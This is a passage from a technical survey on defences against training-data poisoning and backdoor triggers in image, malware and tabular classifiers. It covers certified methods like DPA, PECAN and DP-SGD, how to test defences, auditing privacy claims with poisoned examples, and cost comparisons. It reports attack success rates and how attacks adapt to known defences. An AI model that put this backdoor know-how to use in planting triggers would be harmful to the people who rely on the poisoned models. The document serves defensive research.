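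The kinds of trigger the guarantee covers depend on the checking method. For malware, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN-IBP, which calculates how far each value inside the network could move under any permitted change to the input. For image patches, they used PatchGuard++. A defender can replace the checker with a better one without changing the rest of the defence.

When the attacker could change one feature per example, PECAN had higher certified accuracy than BagFlip on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER at similar clean accuracy. The MNIST result required 3,000 partitions; with 1,200, PECAN's certified accuracy was higher only up to a poisoning rate of 0.42%. PECAN's certificates are deterministic, and the defender can reuse the same models for any number of inputs.

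The results for visible patches are less impressive. These are for the two-class CIFAR-10 test with the 8 × 8 patch:

| Defence | Attack success | Correct on triggered images | Correct on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.54% | 4.46% | 89.74% |
| Friendly noise | 16.74% | 83.26% | 86.02% |
| DPA | 6.21% | 24.60% | 70.00% |
| PECAN | 0.87% | 22.86% | 69.60% |

PECAN stopped nearly all the attacks, but mostly by giving no certified answer, which happened on more than three quarters of the triggered images and 24% of the clean ones. That may be acceptable if a person can look at the rejected images. It is much less acceptable for a car that has to read a sign, because an attacker could use the patch just to prevent a certified answer.

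The patch figures also measure only one attack, so they are not guarantees. PatchGuard++ has a threshold that trades abstentions against missed attacks, and Zhang and colleagues tuned it for the best balance. For MNIST they chose the loosest setting, which makes PECAN identical to DPA, so the MNIST test gives no evidence that the patch check helps.

PECAN did better on malware, cutting average attack success from 66.37% to 2.19%. The attacker had changed important features in 0.1% of the training programs so that the model would associate those values with harmless software.

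### Models that each see only some features

A defender can also divide the features instead of the examples. In feature partition aggregation (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023, *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*), each base model trains on every example but uses only its own subset of the features. TextGuard divides words in much the same way.

If an attacker controls ten features, at most ten base models receive altered values, in training or in use. The attacker cannot change the outcome of the vote if the winner leads by more than twenty votes. This holds even if the attacker changes those ten features in every training example and in the test input.

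Training each model on only some of the columns suits data whose columns come from different suppliers. A bank might combine its own records with income data from one company and address data from another. If one supplier is hostile, every record contains poison. DPA then guarantees nothing, but models that don't use that supplier's columns remain clean.

Feature partition aggregation works poorly on images with large patches. An 8 × 8 patch covers 64 pixels, so the defender needs at least 129 base models to certify anything. Zhang and colleagues used 256, which left each model with only four pixels. The base models could only guess, and the ensemble gave no certified answers. A patch that appears in a different place in each image is even harder to defend against, because the affected pixel positions add up across the dataset. The proof also assumes that the attacker only modifies existing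 examples, whereas PECAN also covers insertions and deletions. The method performed well on malware, where the trigger occupies a fixed set of features.

### Joining input noise to DPA

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines a training guarantee with input smoothing in a single formula. As before, it treats DPA as a random choice of one partition out of *N*. For *R* changes to the training data and input noise with privacy profile $\delta_{\text{test}}(\varepsilon)$, the joint profile is

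$$\delta_{\text{joint}}(\varepsilon)=\frac RN+\left(1-\frac RN\right)\delta_{\text{test}}(\varepsilon)$$

With probability *R*/*N*, the chosen partition contains poison and its base model could output anything. Otherwise the base model is clean, and only the change to the input matters.

Suppose there are 100 partitions, the attacker makes ten changes to the training data, the input noise is 0.5 and the attacker moves the input by 0.25. Without any attack, the right class gets 95% of the votes over all base models and noisy copies. Its share after the attack has a lower limit, which the defender finds in four steps:

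1. In the worst case, the ten poisoned base models had all voted for the right class. Removing them leaves 85 of the original 95 points, spread over 90 clean base models.
2. Among the clean base models, the right class therefore has a share of 85/90, or 94.4%.
3. The change to the input can reduce this to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.944) − 0.25/0.5) = Φ(1.593 − 0.5) = 86.3%.
4. The clean base models are 90% of the ensemble, so the right class keeps at least 0.9 × 86.3% = 77.7% of all votes.

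This is well above half, so the prediction holds. Without the change to the input, the limit would be 85%.

The paper also combines input noise with DP-SGD. Under the earlier approximation, which treats private training as one dose of Gaussian noise, the effects of the poison and the trigger combine like the sides of a right triangle. For a 95% share, this approximation and the DPA formula give the following certificates on CIFAR-10:

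| Change to the input | DPA, 100 partitions | DP-SGD, ten passes, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 38 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 12 |

DPA starts with the larger certificate but loses more of it as the trigger grows. As before, the comparison assumes equal vote shares.

The paper tested both combinations on CIFAR-10 with these settings, and on MNIST with 100 and 130 partitions and eight passes of DP-SGD. The DPA base models trained on images with as much noise as the inputs they would later classify. Another MNIST test, with DP-SGD, covered an attacker who can alter training images only slightly. It added noise of 0.2 to the images and allowed the attacker to move the test input by 0.2.

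Adding noise to the input makes the DPA certificate probabilistic, because the defender has to estimate the vote share from a sample of noisy copies. Using more copies requires more predictions but no extra training. A replaced training example should still count as two changes, as in ordinary DPA.

### How large a trigger the proofs cover

A change of 0.25 sounds considerable on a scale from black to white, but it is the limit for the whole image, not for each pixel:

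| Change to one image | Distance |
|---|---|
| Trigger in the *RAB* tests | 0.1 |
| Every colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph changes by 1 out of 255 | 0.22 |
| One MNIST pixel goes from black to white | 1 |
| Every colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph changes by 8 out of 255 | 1.7 |
| A 4 × 4 patch on an MNIST digit goes from black to white | 4 |
| An 8 × 8 patch changes each colour value under it by half its range | 6.9 |

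With noise of 0.5 and a 95% vote share, the certificate extends only to 0.82 even without poison, which is too small to cover one white pixel. Covering the 4 × 4 patch would take noise of about 2.4, more than twice the difference between black and white, which would make every digit unrecognisable. Even the nearly invisible clean-label patterns are too large for the certificate to cover.

Input noise therefore does not guarantee protection against triggers such as a bright corner or a Post-it note. For a patch of known maximum size, PECAN with a patch checker is the better choice if the application can tolerate many abstentions. Feature partition aggregation is more suitable for a trigger limited to a few columns of a table.

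None of these methods covers a trigger that is a natural part of the scene. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that certificates for small changes do not apply to such triggers or to physical objects. It also notes that a small change should sometimes alter the answer, as when a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1 turns it into a 7. A certificate that covered this change would force the model to ignore the line.

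For triggers outside these limits, a defender can still use ordinary DPA and test separately whether triggers affect predictions without poison. To do this, the defender adds likely triggers to test inputs and runs them through a model trained only on trusted data. If the model still answers correctly, the triggers have little effect without the poison that the DPA certificate covers.

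## Testing a defence and comparing costs

Most defenders must rely partly on experiments, because certificates that cover a visible trigger are either very small or leave many inputs without an answer. But experiments can also mislead, because a small change to the network or the training settings can make an attack fail, and a useless defence then appears to have stopped it.

### A test procedure

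1. Write down what the attacker can change, how to count the changes, and the largest number to defend against. The source of the data gives a first estimate. For Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a Google Images search for each CIFAR-10 class showed that the most common website supplied 5 to 14 of the first 100 results. Whoever controls such a site might poison a tenth of one class.
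2. Poison the data and train an ordinary model with the network, optimiser and augmentation of the real system. If the attack fails, strengthen it or choose another before testing any defence.
3. Train models with and without the poison, and with and without the defence, which makes four combinations. Measure clean accuracy on all four, and attack success and accuracy on triggered inputs where there is a trigger.
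4. Repeat with new random seeds and new target images, and report the spread as well as the average.
5. Vary the number of poisoned examples and the size, position and type of trigger.
6. Tell the attacker how the defence works. If it changes the training, the attacker prepares the poison on models trained in the same way. If it transforms inputs, the attacker looks for a trigger that survives. When researchers did this to four-way mixup, attack success rose from 5% to 55%.

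The number of runs matters most for attacks on a single target image, which either work or fail in each run. If such an attack fails in all of 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it fails in all of 100 runs, that upper limit drops to 3%.

Researchers most often leave out the test of the defence without the poison, which shows how much the defence harms a model in normal use. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, ran eight defences, mostly repairs of finished models, on a backdoored CIFAR-10 model and on a twin trained with the same settings and at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor. Seven defences lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined it. One of the seven, SAU, lowered accuracy by 1.39 points on the backdoored model but by 2.70 on the twin, so testing only the backdoored model would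 have understated the loss.

Some defences appear to improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues found one cause in a widely used benchmark. Its settings for three attacks never lowered the learning rate, which left the models undertrained, and defences that involve fine-tuning then completed the training. On the twin for one of these attacks, three defences raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. Once the learning-rate schedule was corrected, the same three lowered it by 0.78 points. The large accuracy gain reported for CutMix also started from a model that was already impaired.

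### Settings that change attack success

Schwarzschild and colleagues reran four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 under roughly their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. The hidden-trigger attack alters images so that the network's internal representations of them resemble those of images with a patch. The table gives attack success over 100 runs:

| Conditions | Poison Frogs | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger |
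|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training with augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the network | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| A network the attacker did not use | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Features pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |

(The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12% for Convex Polytope.) If a researcher tests Poison Frogs on the original network without a defence and on ResNet-18 with one, attack success falls by 88 percentage points even if the defence does nothing. Flipping the target photograph left to right also cut Poison Frogs' success from 92% to 7%, so the attack is a weak threat to a camera that sees an object from many angles.

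The percentage of poisoned data doesn't fully describe an attack, because success also depends on the size of the training set. With 1% of the images poisoned, the clean-label backdoor succeeded 6% of the time on 500 training images and 92% of the time on 50,000. Over the same increase, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%. Partitioning gives each model in an ensemble a smaller training set, so the extra resistance that Wang and Feizi saw in ensembles may depend on the attack.

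For a fairer comparison, Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark in which every attack may change each colour value by at most 8. When they trained CIFAR-10 models from scratch with 500 poisoned images, Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time and none of the other five attacks exceeded 3%. When they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network that the attacker knew, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time. A defender should test against the attack that suits the way the real model is trained.

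Later papers have not fixed these problems. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence and about 5% reported running time. They then tested 15 defences, none of which was a partition ensemble or DP-SGD. They used each defence's default settings, which may have put some at a disadvantage. On ImageNet, only MetaSift stopped three standard attacks while keeping accuracy high. Most of the others left the backdoor working or destroyed the model's accuracy.

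The same tests show why the amount of poison and the number of runs matter. As the poisoned share of CIFAR-100 rose from 0.5% to 20%, average attack success against MetaSift rose from 8.3% to 68.3%. Against another defence, PDB, it fell from 34.3% to 20.7%, so testing only with a lot of poison can miss weaknesses that appear with little. In ten repeats of one patch attack, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half.

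### Reading a proof and an attack together

A certificate gives a budget within which no attack can change a prediction, and a successful attack gives a budget that is enough to change it. Suppose a photograph's predicted label is certified against nine changes to the training set, and an attack changes the label with 40. The smallest number of changes that can alter the label is then between 10 and 40. A better proof may raise the lower figure, and a better attack may reduce the upper one.

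Both figures must refer to the same training procedure, way of counting and exact input, including any trigger.

If DPA certifies a prediction against nine changes to the training data and an attack flips it with seven, the code contains a mistake, so running attacks below the certified budget is a useful check on the implementation. Over a whole test set, the accuracy under the worst attack at a given budget lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under a real attack.

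*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap for very small models. It expresses the attacker's changes, every training step and the final predictions as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the most damaging attack and a proof that no other attack within the budget does more damage. So far, the method gives exact answers only for small linear models with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples.

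### Auditing a claimed ε with poisoned examples

The guarantee of DP-SGD depends on the code adding enough noise. If it adds too little, the model simply becomes more accurate, so ordinary tests give no warning. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, use poisoned examples to check:

1. Choose *k* poisoned examples and a test for their effect, such as whether the model's loss on a poisoned example is below a threshold. Set the threshold using separate models.
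2. Train many models with the poisoned examples and many without.
3. Find the share of models that pass the test in each group. To allow for chance, take a lower limit $p_1$ on the share with poison and an upper limit $p_0$ on the share without.
4. Calculate

$$\varepsilon_{\text{measured}}=\frac1k\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the ratio of the two probabilities to e<sup>*k*ε</sup>. The true ε is therefore at least the measured value, except with the small probability of error that the auditor chose.

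Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a published method that claimed an ε of 0.21 on MNIST. They created one mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in the corner, then trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it. The loss on that digit was below a threshold for 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it. If the claim had been true, adding the digit could have raised the expected number from 174 to at most about 216. Allowing for chance and for δ, the true ε was at least 2.79.

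The code added too little noise by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. An audit with 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to reject the privacy claim. The error matters for poisoning as well as privacy because a single bad example made an outcome 28 times as likely, while the claimed ε allowed a factor of about 1.2. Adding the correct amount of noise made the model much less accurate.

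Passing an audit proves much less. With 500 models in each group and 99% confidence, the highest ε that the test can show is 4.54, even if it identifies every model correctly, so a claimed ε of 8 can't fail this audit, however wrong it is. By the same calculation, testing that claim with one poisoned example would take about 16,000 models in each group.

The audit may also use weak poison, so a low measurement is poor evidence that a model is safer than its stated ε. On Fashion-MNIST, Jagielski and colleagues measured an ε of at most 0.11 with an ordinary backdoor, even when training used clipping without noise and so had no privacy guarantee. Poison designed to withstand clipping reached the test's maximum of 4.54 in that setting, but no more than 0.89 when the claimed ε was 4. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*,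 also chose starting weights that made the poison easier to detect, and measured 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10 at a claimed ε of 10.

Coding errors are common enough to justify testing for them. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, found 13 violations in 12 open-source privacy libraries. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one example, replays the same random results, and checks whether steps that should not depend on the data still match. A mismatch also shows where the error is.

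Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, audited single training steps on small datasets and found that four implementations leaked more than their stated guarantees allow. The code divided the noisy gradient sum by the actual or expected batch size, which changes when someone adds an example. Dividing by a constant chosen in advance avoids this problem. Audits are also starting to need less computation. The method in *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses a single training run, and it caught all three errors planted in DP-SGD at a claimed ε of 8.

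### What each defence costs

The table uses CIFAR-10 results from the earlier sections. The first two losses share a baseline. Losses marked with an asterisk are not comparable with those two or with each other, because the networks, pretraining or starting accuracies differ.

| Defence | Models to train | Work per prediction | What the defender must trust | Clean accuracy lost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
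| DPA, 50 partitions | 50, each on a fiftieth of the data | 50 model runs | No outside data | 23 points | Certificate for each input |
| SS-DPA, 50 partitions | One feature extractor, 50 small classifiers | One extractor run, 50 small ones | The training images | 2 points | Certificate against label flips |
| DP-SGD from scratch, ε = 8 | 1 | One model run | No outside data | About 13 points* | Almost none against poison |
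| DP-SGD on a pretrained network, ε = 2 | 1 | One model run | The pretrained network | 3 points* | Rules out a tenfold effect from one example |
| CutMix | 1 | One model run | No outside data | Under 1 point* | None |
| Purified training images | 1, and perhaps a purifier | One model run | Usually the purifier | 2–6 points* | None of practical size |
| Purified inputs (SemPurify) | None | About half a second extra | The tagging and generative models | 3 points* | None |

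Private training can also certify single predictions, but this requires training about 1,000 models and running all of them on every input. DPA's main computational burden is prediction rather than training, which may be acceptable for a few thousand medical scans a day but not for a busy photo service.

### A worked choice

Suppose a company has 50,000 crowd-sourced photographs in ten classes and can accept a loss of five percentage points in clean accuracy. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so its results give a rough guide.

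If the crowd only labels photographs the company took itself, an attacker can only flip labels. SS-DPA with 50 partitions loses about two points of accuracy and certifies half of the predictions against 25 flips, so it is a good choice if the attacker can flip at most five labels. To certify a prediction against 500 flips, the standard certificate needs at least 1,001 partitions and a unanimous vote. With 1,000 partitions, accuracy falls by about four points and the median certificate is 392 flips, so most predictions would fall short of the company's target.

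If the crowd also supplied the photographs, five inserted images count as five changes, and certifying a prediction, whatever its class, requires at least 11 partitions. Five replaced images count as ten changes and require 21. DPA with 50 partitions loses far too much accuracy. Using fewer partitions improves accuracy, but probably not enough if the company trains from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained three kinds of network on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and got 60–69% accuracy, compared with 95% for ResNet-18 on the full set. With features pretrained on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 75–80%.

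The company should therefore look for a stronger feature extractor from a trusted source. It can train a small classifier on a twentieth of the photographs and compare its accuracy with that of the best ordinary model. If the gap is no more than about five points, DPA with 20 partitions should meet the limit, and a lead of 11 votes is enough to certify a prediction against five changes. If the gap is much larger, none of the defences in the table offers this certificate within the limit.

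If an attacker can insert 500 photographs, the company has to give up on certifying the classification of each photograph. A majority vote would need at least 1,001 partitions to do this, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 45% with 1,000. Differential privacy would need an ε of about 0.005 to rule out a tenfold effect from 500 examples, which would require far too much noise.

The best remaining option is a defence that has worked in tests. The company could start with Razmi and colleagues' DP-SGD settings for a pretrained network, which limited a patch backdoor with 500 poisoned images to a 1% success rate. It could then apply the full test procedure, including faint clean-label patterns and budgets above 500 poisoned images, where DP-SGD's protection may drop quickly.

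The company could also count poisoned accounts instead of poisoned photographs. Suppose the 500 photographs come from five accounts. If the company assigns photographs to partitions by hashing the account name instead of the photograph, everything from one account goes into the same partition, so five hostile accounts can corrupt at most five base models. A certificate that tolerates five corrupted base models then covers all 500 photographs. This works only if an attacker cannot easily open more accounts and no account is so large that it fills a partition by itself.

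### Combining defences

There is little evidence on combining defences. Abad and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the defences they reviewed combine methods from different stages of training. Gains from defences in the same family can nearly add up. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of ten, the run-off raised DPA's certified accuracy by 2.65 points, Finite Aggregation raised it by 3.87, and the two together raised it by 6.11. Better augmentation also strengthened DPA's certificates, but these results don't show that gains generally add up across families, and two defences that miss the same trigger may be no better than one.

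Whether a proof survives depends on how far one training example can spread its influence:

| Combination | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|
| Augmentation inside each DPA partition | DPA's certificate holds |
| Purifying training images before DPA | It holds if the purifier is fixed in advance and treats each image separately, with any random noise set by that image alone |
| Filtering the whole dataset before DPA | It usually fails |
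| Several altered copies of an image in DP-SGD | The privacy guarantee holds if the code averages their gradients before clipping |
| Mixup with DP-SGD | It holds only if the calculation allows for one original affecting several mixed images |
| DP-SGD inside each DPA partition | Both hold if the random seeds are fixed and secret, but accuracy is likely to suffer twice |

Filtering can be compatible with DP-SGD. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) score each example using only that example and the current private model, then discard the most unusual ones. They prove that two datasets that differ in one example still differ in at most one after filtering, so ε does not increase. A filter that uses group statistics, such as how gradients vary together, may lack this property because one new example can change every other example's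 score.

In audits by Modi and colleagues, the filter reduced the measured ε almost to zero with a negligible loss of accuracy. They accept that this may only mean current audits are too weak to detect the remaining influence. Also, the filter mainly had to remove a single planted example, which is much easier to recognise as unusual than one of several hundred similar examples.
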